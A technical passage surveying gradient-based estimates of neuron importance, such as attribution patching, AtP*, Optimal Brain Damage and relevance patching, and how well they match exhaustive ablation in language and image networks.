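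These settings let many neurons qualify on each text. In Llama 2 7B, 2,000 neurons are 18 percent of a feed-forward layer, whereas the language-specific sets in the original study contain about 0.13 percent of all neurons. Most of the selection must therefore come from requiring a neuron to qualify on every text. If the rankings on different texts were unrelated, only 0.1 percent of neurons would qualify on all of four texts, and adding a few more texts would leave none. Neurons that qualify on all of a thousand texts rank high almost regardless of what the text is about.

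Such neurons need not be specific to a language. A neuron that writes a long vector at the token that opens every text would pass in English, Chinese and Swahili. Zhao and colleagues found that 0.02 percent of all neurons passed in every language they examined, and they kept these in the language-specific sets. As evidence that the sets matter, they report that switching off a language's set almost destroyed the models' ability to summarise text in that language. Chen and colleagues split the neurons that pass for a language into those that pass in all six of their languages and those that don't. Each group contains roughly 0.3 percent of a model's neurons. A neuron in the second group counts as "exclusive" to a language even if it also passes in four others.

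## Estimates from gradients

A layer-local score leaves out everything after the neuron's own layer. The gradient of the loss includes it, because the loss depends on all the later layers. Let $a$ be one neuron's activation at one token, and let $L(a)$ be the loss as a function of $a$ on a fixed input. Ablation replaces $a$ with another value $a'$. A Taylor series expands the resulting change in loss in powers of $a'-a$:

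$$L(a') - L(a) = (a'-a)\,L'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^2\,L''(a) + \dots$$

The first-order estimate keeps only the first term, the change in activation times the gradient $L'(a)$. For zero ablation, this is $-a\,L'(a)$. If the neuron is ablated at every token, the estimate is the sum of these products over the tokens.

One backward pass computes $L'$ for every neuron in the model, working back from the loss towards the input. The derivative at each activation is a sum over the values that the activation feeds directly, where each term is that value's derivative times its slope with respect to the activation. The pass has already computed those later derivatives, so each activation needs only one more step. The gradients can share this work because they are all taken on the same unaltered run, but ablating a neuron changes the values in all later layers, which must be recomputed for each ablation.

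For feed-forward neuron $k$, with activations $h_{tk}$ and output weights $w_k$, the estimate for zero ablation is

$$-\sum_t h_{tk}\,(w_k \cdot g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream after the block, at token $t$. PLND's score, $\lVert h_k\rVert \cdot \lVert w_k\rVert$, combines the same activations and weights but ignores the direction in which the neuron writes.

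In the earlier example of a model that normalises the vector (3, 10), the true changes were +1.01 for the neuron that writes (0, 10) and −0.13 for the one that writes (1, 0). The first-order estimates are +0.37 and −0.12, so both signs and the order are right. The estimate for the second neuron is nearly exact, but the estimate for the first is far too low because a change of 10 takes the vector well outside the region where the output is close to linear.

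### Gates and the choice of loss

The idea dates from 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, used it to trim small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid removing every unit in turn, they imagined a gate $\alpha$ that multiplies the unit's output, with the value 1 for an intact unit and 0 for a removed one, and used the slope at 1 to predict the whole drop from 1 to 0:

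$$\rho_i = E_{\alpha_i=0} - E_{\alpha_i=1} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}$$

Because the gate multiplies the activation, this derivative equals $a\,\partial E/\partial a$, so the estimate is the same as the one above. The gate stays at 1, so a program can leave it out.

One of their test networks had four inputs, and only the first was necessary. That input's true relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was 0.46, while both figures were close to zero for the other inputs. The estimate was highest for the right input but was only about a twelfth of the true value, probably because training had pushed the units towards the flat part of their activation function.

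Mozer and Smolensky also found that the estimate depends on how one measures error. They trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a rule covering fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. When they measured error as the absolute difference between output and target, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared difference, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which reverses the order. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, so cases the network has learned more precisely contribute less to the estimate. This network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases more precisely than the exception.

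This problem is extreme when the measure is at its minimum for the intact model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original predictions is such a measure. It is zero before any ablation and can't be negative, so its gradient is zero and every neuron gets a score of zero. First-order estimates therefore can't use Li and Janson's preferred comparison with the original predictions.

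The ordinary loss also flattens out when the model is confident in the right token, though less severely. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.999, the loss changes by only 0.001 per unit of the token's logit. The difference between two logits doesn't flatten out like this. Kramár and colleagues note that it is linear in the final logits and so may favour gradient methods, but it requires a meaningful wrong answer to compare with the right one.

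### Curvature and repair

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, argued that the first-order term is useless for a fully trained network, since training stops where the gradient of the average error is zero. They wrote the change in error after changing the weights $u_i$ as

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots$$

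where $g_i$ is the gradient and the second derivatives $h_{ij}$ form the Hessian matrix. Convergence removes the first sum. Assuming that the effects of several deletions simply add up removes the sum over pairs, and assuming that the error is nearly quadratic removes the rest. The estimated cost of deleting weight $k$, its saliency, is then

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

A procedure much like an ordinary backward pass computes the $h_{kk}$ with about as much computation as a gradient. The full Hessian had 6.5 million entries even for Le Cun and colleagues' digit recogniser, which had about 2,600 weights. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual error well until about 800 weights were removed. Beyond that, the predicted and actual errors diverged, which they attributed to the neglected pairwise and higher-order terms.

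Leaving out the pair terms introduces no error when only one weight is removed, because each of these terms is zero unless two weights change. But a neuron has many weights, so adding up their saliencies leaves out the interactions between them. A gate avoids this by treating the whole neuron as one variable.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the full Hessian and changed the question. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes weight $w_q$ and at the same time adjusts all the others to limit the damage. Minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta w^T H\,\delta w$ under the condition that $w_q$ becomes zero gives the adjustment and its cost:

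$$\delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $e_q$ is a vector with 1 in position $q$ and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, their second derivatives are both 1, and their cross term is 0.9, as can happen when two inputs carry nearly the same signal. Deleting one weight raises the error by 0.5, which equals its Optimal Brain Damage score. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the other weight to 1.9 to compensate, and so gives the deleted weight a score of 0.095. This score estimates the increase in error after the adjustment, which can never exceed the increase from deletion alone. It is the right figure for an engineer who plans to adjust the remaining weights, but it is too low as an estimate of ablation, because the intact network relies on the weight even if another could be adjusted to replace it.

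The difference can change which weight is deleted. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Over several training runs, only their method deleted a suitable weight every time. In the run they show, the network could not learn the task after the other methods' deletions, even with retraining.

The full method needs the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ entries for Llama 2 7B. SparseGPT makes the method practical by working on one layer at a time. Apart from a constant factor and the stabilising term, its score, described in the previous section, is the formula for $L_q$ with the layer's $X^TX$ in place of the Hessian.

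### Averages over inputs

Le Cun and colleagues' argument also applies to neurons. For a feed-forward neuron, the first-order estimate equals minus the sum of each output weight times its gradient. If training has brought the average gradient of every weight to zero, the average estimate is zero for every neuron, even one whose removal would do real harm. The estimates for individual inputs can still be large, but the positive and negative values cancel in the average.

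For example, suppose a model has one weight and outputs that weight, and its loss is half the squared distance from a target. The weight is 1, which is the best value because the target is 0 for half the examples and 2 for the other half.

| | Target 0 | Target 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change in loss when the weight becomes 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| First-order estimate | −1 | +1 | 0 |
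| Size of the first-order estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of the first-order estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The signed estimate averages to zero. Taking the absolute value or the square on each example prevents this, but the average then estimates how strongly the weight affects a typical example instead. Here the true changes average 0.5, while their absolute values average 1. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the size of its average effect, but when they estimate it, they take the absolute value before averaging so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel. A neuron that helps on half the inputs and harms equally on the rest then gets a high estimate, although its importance is zero by their definition.

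Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, chose the square. They wanted a score for image classifiers that doesn't assume every removal raises the loss, since real training leaves some neurons whose removal lowers it. They therefore defined importance as the squared change in loss and approximated it for a single weight by

$$\mathcal{I}_m = \big(E(W) - E(W \mid w_m = 0)\big)^2 \approx (g_m w_m)^2$$

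Their second-order version subtracts a curvature term inside the bracket. The printed formula uses a whole row of the Hessian, but in practice they use only the Hessian's diagonal, which is all that removing a single weight requires.

For a whole neuron there are two ways to combine the weights. A gate $z_m$ placed after the neuron adds the products before squaring:

$$\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_m}\right)^2 = \Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2$$

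The alternative is to square each product before adding, $\sum_s (g_s w_s)^2$. If a neuron has two weights with products of 3 and −3, the gate gives 0 and the alternative gives 18. Zero is the correct first-order estimate for removing the neuron, because both weights are removed together and their first-order effects cancel. But Molchanov and colleagues found that the gate's estimate agrees poorly with true importance when the set of weights is very large, which they attribute to gradients that average to nearly zero at convergence.

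They also average the gradient over a batch before squaring it. In their ImageNet batches of 256 images, most opposing effects cancel in the average, which squaring first would have prevented. Only a random imbalance remains in each batch. This imbalance is larger for neurons whose gradients vary more between images, so the score can still rank neurons if it is computed from enough batches.

Another reason to square the first-order score is that it can then recover second-order information from the spread of gradients across examples. When the average gradient is zero, the average squared gradient is the gradient's variance, and Molchanov and colleagues show that for a log-likelihood loss this is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. If the model's predicted probabilities match the data, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, and the squared first-order score is twice the Optimal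 Brain Damage saliency. In the table, these values are 1 and 0.5.

Averaging squared effects can rank neurons differently from averaging absolute effects, because squaring gives more weight to neurons that have large effects on a few inputs. Suppose neuron A changes the loss by 1 on each of 100 inputs, while neuron B changes it by 10 on five of them and has no effect on the rest. A ranks higher by average absolute effect (1 versus 0.5), but B ranks higher by average squared effect (5 versus 1).

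Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, give the example of a specialist neuron that detects whiskers, which may be vital for recognising cats but unimportant on average over all classes. They compute a separate first-order score for each class. Ranking neurons by their highest class score proved too sensitive to single classes and lowered overall accuracy, so they used an average of quantiles, which lies between the maximum and the mean.

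### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the first-order estimate to activation patching in language models. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues,

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{noise}) - n(x_{clean})\big)^T \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{clean}}$$

The method runs one forward pass on each of the two texts to get the activations, and one backward pass to get the gradients. It then needs only a subtraction and a multiplication for each neuron at each token. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to four forward passes. Patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, 30,000 times as many.

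The gradient has to come from the run that the patch alters. The formula above is for noising, so it uses the gradient on the clean text. Nanda mostly uses denoising, which requires the gradient on the corrupted text. The two estimates use the same difference in activation but different gradients. If they differ in size, the model is not close to linear between the two texts, and at least one estimate is poor.

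Scores within a layer add up, so the score of a feed-forward block is the sum of its neurons' scores. Adding scores across layers would count some effects twice, because the gradient at an early neuron already includes its effects through later ones. Syed and colleagues use the same algebra to score the connections between components, multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at another's input.

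A backward pass has to keep the activations of every layer in memory. Li and Bhaskara propose a variant for language models that needs no more memory than a forward pass. It uses zeroth-order estimation, which infers gradients from how the loss changes under random perturbations. The resulting estimates are noisier, so the method also has to reduce their variance.

Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter. They rank all components by the estimate, then patch the highest-ranking ones individually. A false positive wastes one forward pass, but a false negative is worse because an important neuron with a low estimate is never patched individually.

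### Saturation

Saturation is a common source of false negatives. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At an input of 6 its value is 0.998. Setting the input to 0 lowers the output by 0.498, to 0.5, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$.

| Method | Drop in output when the input goes from 6 to 0 |
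|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.498 |
| Slope at 6 | 0.015 |
| Slope and curvature at 6 | 0.059 |
| Slope at the midpoint, 3 | 0.271 |
| Average slope at 5, 3 and 1 | 0.497 |

Adding the second-order term helps little because the function's slope and curvature are both tiny around 6, so Optimal Brain Damage would fail here too. Gradients can also overestimate a change. If a patch raises the input from 0 to 6, the slope at 0 gives an estimated rise of 1.5, three times the true change. Syed and colleagues found this pattern for a connection whose effect their method overestimated. As they gradually moved its activation from the clean to the corrupted value, the effect grew more and more slowly.

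Saturation distorts the estimates for feed-forward neurons less if the method scores the neurons after their activation function instead of before it. Kramár and colleagues do this because it makes the loss closer to linear in the neuron's value without changing the result of an actual patch. Saturation in later layers can still cause errors.

The midpoint does better than either end for a reason that holds generally. Let $\Delta = a' - a$. The error of the endpoint estimate starts with $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2 L''$, whereas for the midpoint the second-order terms cancel:

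$$L(a') - L(a) = \Delta\,L'\!\left(a + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{24}\Delta^3 L''' + \dots$$

Halving a small change therefore cuts the endpoint estimate's error to a quarter and the midpoint estimate's to an eighth. The midpoint estimate is exact for a quadratic loss. In the model with one weight, the slopes at 0.5 give changes of −0.5 and +1.5, which match the true changes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the midpoint gradient also leaves only a third-order error when the whole residual-stream vector is patched at one location. The theorem doesn't carry over to single neurons scored together.

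### Moving one neuron or all of them

With more points between the two ends, the average slope approaches an integral, and the estimate becomes exact:

$$L(a') - L(a) = \int_a^{a'} L'(s)\,ds$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, with $s$ running along the neuron's own path while every other neuron in its layer keeps its original value. It saves no computation over ablation, because each point on the path requires a forward and a backward pass for that neuron alone, while ablating the neuron requires a single forward pass.

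To share the passes, one has to move the neurons together. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining predictions, follows a straight line from one complete set of values to another. Applied to the neurons of a layer, with $n$ as the vector of their activations and $n'$ as the vector of replacements, it gives neuron $k$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (n'_k - n_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n_k}\big(n + s(n'-n)\big)\,ds$$

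Each point now covers every neuron in the layer, so ten points in each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B take 320 forward and 320 backward passes. Ablating one neuron at a time takes 352,256 forward passes. The scores in a layer add up exactly to the effect of replacing all its neurons at once.

They need not equal the effects of replacing the neurons one at a time. Let the output be $ab$, with $a = b = 1$. Ablating either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. On the joint path both neurons shrink together, and when both have the value $s$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $b = s$. Its average between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so each neuron gets 1/2. Ablation and the joint path also disagree when either neuron is enough by itself:

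| Output at $a = b = 1$ | Effect of ablating $a$ | Slope at the intact values | Joint path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ (both necessary) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $a + b - ab$ (either sufficient) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Using more points on the joint path doesn't bring its estimates closer to single-neuron ablation, because the joint path divides the effect of removing both neurons between them. This can help detect neurons that can replace each other, which single ablations miss. The ordinary gradient is exact in both cases, because each output is linear in $a$ when $b$ stays fixed.

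The same problem limits the midpoint gradient when it scores all the neurons in a layer from one pass at their joint midpoint. Write $H_{kj}$ for the second derivative with respect to neurons $k$ and $j$, and $\Delta_k$ for the change in neuron $k$. The expansion in Tanyel and Ayvaz's proof, applied to a single neuron, leaves these second-order errors (true effect minus estimate):

$$\text{endpoint: } \tfrac{1}{2}H_{kk}\Delta_k^2 \qquad\qquad \text{joint midpoint: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne k} H_{kj}\,\Delta_k\,\Delta_j$$

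Taking the gradient at the midpoint removes the error from the neuron's own curvature but introduces an error from its interactions with every other neuron in the layer. This improves the estimate when single neurons saturate and makes it worse when neurons mainly work in combination. A feed-forward neuron contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so the error from its own curvature may well be smaller than the error from interactions.

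### Recomputing attention

Query and key neurons feed directly into the softmax, which often saturates. If a token attends to two others with scores of 6 and 0, the weights are 0.998 and 0.002. Changing the first key so that its score falls to 0 makes the weights equal. This moves almost half of the attention to the other token, but the gradient predicts hardly any shift. The example in the table above applies exactly, because when only one key varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score.

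Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, calculates this step exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. It combines the query from the noise text with the keys from the clean text, runs the softmax, and multiplies the change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights:

$$\hat I^{Q}(n) = \big(\mathrm{attn}(n)_{patch} - \mathrm{attn}(n)_{clean}\big)^T \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{attn}(n)}$$

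For a key, the estimate adds up such terms over all the queries that attend to it. The computation needed to do this directly for all keys grows with the cube of the text's length, but a more efficient method reduces this to the square. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

PLND also recomputes the softmax. The difference lies in the next step, where the 2025 version multiplies the change in attention by the value vectors and takes a length, and AtP\* multiplies it by the gradient. The latter says whether the shift in attention raises or lowers the loss. AtP\* treats the whole query vector of a head at one token as a single component, but the two methods fit together. For column $n$ of $W_Q$ under zero ablation, PLND's formula gives the new attention weights $A'_n$, once corrected for rotary encoding, and

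$$\sum_{i,j} (A'_n - A)_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

then estimates the output effect of that single column. The tensor of attention changes is as large as in PLND, so memory again limits the length of the text.

### Effects that cancel inside the network

A neuron can raise the loss by one route through the network and lower it by another. Its direct effect reaches the output along the residual stream, while its indirect effects pass through later layers. Suppose replacing the neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of only 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

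GradDrop, the other step in AtP\*, breaks up such cancellations by blocking one layer at a time. For each of the model's $N$ layers, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and calculates a new estimate $\hat I_\ell$ for every component. It then averages the absolute values:

$$\hat c(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|\right]$$

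The sum is divided by $N-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the model in the example has 10 layers, and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.1. GradDrop's score is 10.8/9 = 1.2. With 36 layers, as in Pythia-12B, it would be 0.38. So the score keeps the neuron in the ranking but doesn't estimate the effect's size well.

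GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the improvement for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop helped most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many pairs of texts reduces the need for GradDrop, since effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

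Both repairs can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. If the components' effects add up, the difference is an unbiased estimate of that component's effect, and they use a significance test to set an upper limit on the effects the ranking has missed. The check is least reliable when components interact strongly.

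A gradient can also identify a neuron or head that ablation misses. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 small, which change their behaviour when another head fails. The changes are nonlinear and cancel out over the full step from the corrupted to the clean value, so activation patching finds no effect. The gradient at the starting point can still be large, so the estimate marks the head as important, though perhaps with the wrong sign.

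### Relevance rules

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep the activation difference from attribution patching but replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique divides a model's output among its inputs by working backwards with a separate rule for each kind of layer. Their method, relevance patching, takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes it as a replacement model with the same forward pass and a modified backward pass that treats some quantities as constants.

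For SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, the relevance rule treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant. Its slope is therefore the output divided by the input, and its estimate follows a straight line to the origin instead of the tangent. SiLU has its minimum of about −0.28 at an input of about −1.28, where the gradient is zero. Setting that input to zero changes the output by 0.28. The gradient predicts no change, while the relevance rule predicts the change exactly. The rule is exact only when the input is replaced with zero, because SiLU(0) = 0, and can be wrong when it is replaced with a value from another text.

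For normalisation, the rule treats the divisor as a constant. Rescaling the whole residual stream doesn't change the normalised vector, so the first-order estimates for removing each of its parts add up to zero. With a constant divisor, they add up to the change from removing the entire output. In the example with the vector (3, 10), the rule is accurate for the neuron that writes (1, 0), estimating a change of −0.14 when the true change is −0.13. But it assigns 0 to the neuron that writes (0, 10), whose removal changes the output by 1.01, because that neuron affects the output only through the divisor.

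Unlike AtP\*'s repair, the attention rule treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys. Relevance patching with this rule can score value neurons, but it gives every query and key neuron a score of zero.

Where two values multiply each other, as in the gated feed-forward block, the rule halves the gradient to each. For $ab$ at $a = b = 1$ it gives each factor 1/2, as the joint path does, whereas ablating either factor changes the product by 1. The halving helps when one earlier neuron with activation $x = 1$ supplies both factors. The output is then $x^2$, and removing the neuron changes it by 1. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 2, because it counts the neuron once through each factor, while the halved gradient gives 1. The rule therefore matches ablation only when both factors come from the same source. It affects a feed-forward neuron's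 score along every route through the gates of later layers, but not through the neuron's own gate, because the neuron's activation is the product itself.

All these rules aim for conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the output. Ablation effects don't have this property. For the product $ab$, they add up to twice the output. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless found that relevance patching tracks activation patching more closely than the plain gradient does, especially for the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks. Replacing a whole block is a much larger change than replacing one neuron, so the plain gradient's error can be larger.

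## Comparisons with exhaustive removal in image networks

First-order scores are easiest to check in image classifiers, because many have only a few thousand neurons and researchers can ablate them all. Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map that holds its response at every position. Most of these studies treat a whole filter as one neuron and ablate it by setting its feature map to zero. Pruning researchers call the ranking from a full set of ablations the oracle.

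They usually compare a score with the oracle by Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons and $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

### Birds, flowers and ImageNet

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned the classifier VGG-16 to tell 200 species of birds apart. They then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps, one at a time, and measured the loss on nearly 6,000 training images, which takes about 25 million forward passes. Many removals barely changed the loss, a few raised it sharply, and some lowered it slightly.

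Their score averages the absolute value of the first-order estimate over the images. They compared it with an oracle that ranks maps by the absolute change in loss, and did the same for simpler scores such as the size of a filter's weights and its mean activation:

| Network and task | First-order, within layers | First-order, all layers | First-order, all layers, rescaled | Weight size, within layers | Mean activation, within layers |
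|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The first-order score did best within layers on the four fine-tuned networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it was no better than weight size. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since a network adapted to birds can keep large-weight filters that are unnecessary for its new task. Agreement also varied with depth. In VGG-16 on birds, it was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last.

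Across layers, the raw scores matched exhaustive removal poorly. One likely reason is that the formula averages over the positions in a feature map. Removing the map changes all positions at once, so the first-order estimate should be a sum. A first-layer map in VGG-16 has 50,176 positions and a last-layer map has 196, so averaging shrinks the first layer's scores 256 times more. Molchanov and colleagues corrected for differences in scale by dividing each layer's scores by their Euclidean norm. This raised the correlation on birds from 0.14 to 0.73, but it also gives every layer the same overall importance, even if some layers matter more than others.

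Activation alone did even worse in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which picked the ten highest-scoring filters for each image and measured how much ablating each one lowered the predicted class's logit. The Pearson correlation between score and logit drop, which compares values instead of ranks, was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation. The paper cautions that this ablation resembles gradient times activation by construction. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports that a neuron's selectivity for one class also doesn't correlate strongly with how much ablating it affects accuracy.

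### Three larger networks

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues tested the squared first-order score from the previous section on three ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet-101, they ablated the filters in the first two convolutional layers of every residual block (a group of layers whose output is added to its input). In DenseNet-201, they ablated the features after the first convolution in every dense layer. For the third network, VGG11-BN, they replaced the dropout layers (which switch off random neurons during training) with batch normalisation and fine-tuned the network to 70.8 percent accuracy.

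The oracle score for each filter was the squared change in loss when that filter alone was set to zero, measured on a few thousand training images. A second oracle, computed from test images, had a correlation of 0.957 with the first. Using the test oracle instead changed the methods' correlations by 0.04 on average and left their order unchanged. A difference of 0.02 between two methods' correlations therefore means little, and a method with a correlation of 0.965 agrees with the training oracle about as well as the test oracle does.

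| Spearman correlation with the oracle | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score, all layers | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| First-order score, within layers | 0.870 | 0.974 | 0.849 |
| Weight magnitude, all layers | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| Weight magnitude, within layers | 0.651 | 0.603 | 0.737 |
| 2016 method, all layers | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| 2016 method, within layers | 0.586 | 0.581 | 0.699 |

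These are strong results for a score that needs only gradients, but they concern the order of the neurons more than the size of their effects. Molchanov and colleagues conclude from Pearson correlations above 0.92 in ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 that they can predict the change in loss almost exactly for every neuron. However, a Pearson correlation can be high even when every prediction is too small by the same factor, and a few extreme values can dominate it. In VGG11-BN, the score ranked the neurons almost perfectly, but the Pearson correlation across all layers was only 0.798.

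### Pooled and within-layer correlations

A correlation over all layers can be high even if a score knows nothing about the neurons within a layer. Suppose a network has ten layers of three neurons, and every neuron in one layer matters more than every neuron in the next. A score puts the layers in the right order but reverses the three neurons inside each one. The correlation within every layer is −1. Over all 30 neurons, the squared rank differences add up to 80, so

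$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 80}{30 \times 899} = 0.98$$

The 2016 method comes close to this in VGG11-BN, with a correlation of 0.968 over all layers and 0.581 within them. Weight magnitude shows the opposite pattern in DenseNet-201. It orders the neurons within a layer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.737, but the layers' weights have different scales, and the correlation over the whole network drops to 0.300.

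In VGG11-BN, comparing only neurons in the same layer lowers the first-order score's rank correlation much less than the 2016 method's. Some drop is expected, because neurons in different layers often differ greatly in importance, so they are easy to rank. Kendall's coefficient, another rank correlation, is more concrete. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For ResNet-101 it was 0.843 over all layers and 0.710 within them, so the score ranks two filters correctly about 92 percent of the time across the whole network and about 86 percent of the time within a layer.

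The within-layer figure is also an average that weights every layer equally, regardless of its number of neurons. VGG11 has 2,752 convolutional filters and 8,192 neurons in its two hidden fully connected layers. Those two layers can therefore dominate a pooled correlation, but they are only two of the ten layers in the average.

An engineer who removes the lowest-scoring neurons from anywhere in the network needs an accurate ranking across all layers. Only the ranking within each layer matters for procedures like PLND's released code, which takes a fixed number of neurons from each layer.

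### Measuring before or after batch normalisation

The first-order score can also correlate only weakly with the oracle if the gate is in the wrong place. Molchanov and colleagues found this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each residual block contains two convolutional layers, conv1 and conv2, with batch normalisation between them. When they moved conv1's gate from after the normalisation to before it, the correlation for conv1 fell from 0.955 to 0.275. For conv2, whose gate did not move, it stayed at 0.811. The correlation over all layers fell from 0.924 to 0.295.

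They attribute the drop to batch normalisation, and a little algebra shows how it can arise. For each filter, batch normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's responses over the current batch of images. A gate $\alpha$ in front of this step multiplies $x$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alike, so it cancels. For example, responses of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and become −1 and 1 before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied. Halving the responses gives 0.5 and 1.5, which also become −1 and 1.

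The output therefore stays the same as the gate closes, until the gate reaches zero, when all responses are zero and the filter passes on only the constant $\beta$. The slope at $\alpha = 1$ is zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the first-order estimate does not reflect the damage. This is an extreme case of the saturation described in the previous section. A gate after the normalisation avoids the problem because it scales the whole output, including $\beta$.

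Another result in the same experiment fits this explanation. If the gate has no effect on the batch's total loss, the individual images' contributions to its gradient must cancel. Squaring the contributions before averaging prevents the cancellation, and the gate before the normalisation then reached 0.642 for conv1 and 0.900 over all layers. The 2016 method works on the layers' outputs, so batch normalisation may also partly explain why it did poorly in ResNet-101.

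### Good correlation, bad pruning

Optimal Brain Damage uses curvature to estimate how much removing a neuron changes the loss. Molchanov and colleagues squared these estimates to compare them with the oracle, which was a squared change in loss, and found a correlation of 0.901 over all layers of ResNet-18. But the method did badly when they used it to prune the same network without fine-tuning. For pruning, they followed the original method and removed the neurons with the lowest signed estimates, without squaring them.

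Suppose the estimates for two neurons are 0.1 and −3. Squaring them gives 0.01 and 9, which makes the second neuron rank as far more important. A signed ranking puts that neuron last, so the method removes it first. Optimal Brain Damage was meant for a network at a minimum of the error, where no curvature is negative, but in deep networks some of the estimates are negative.

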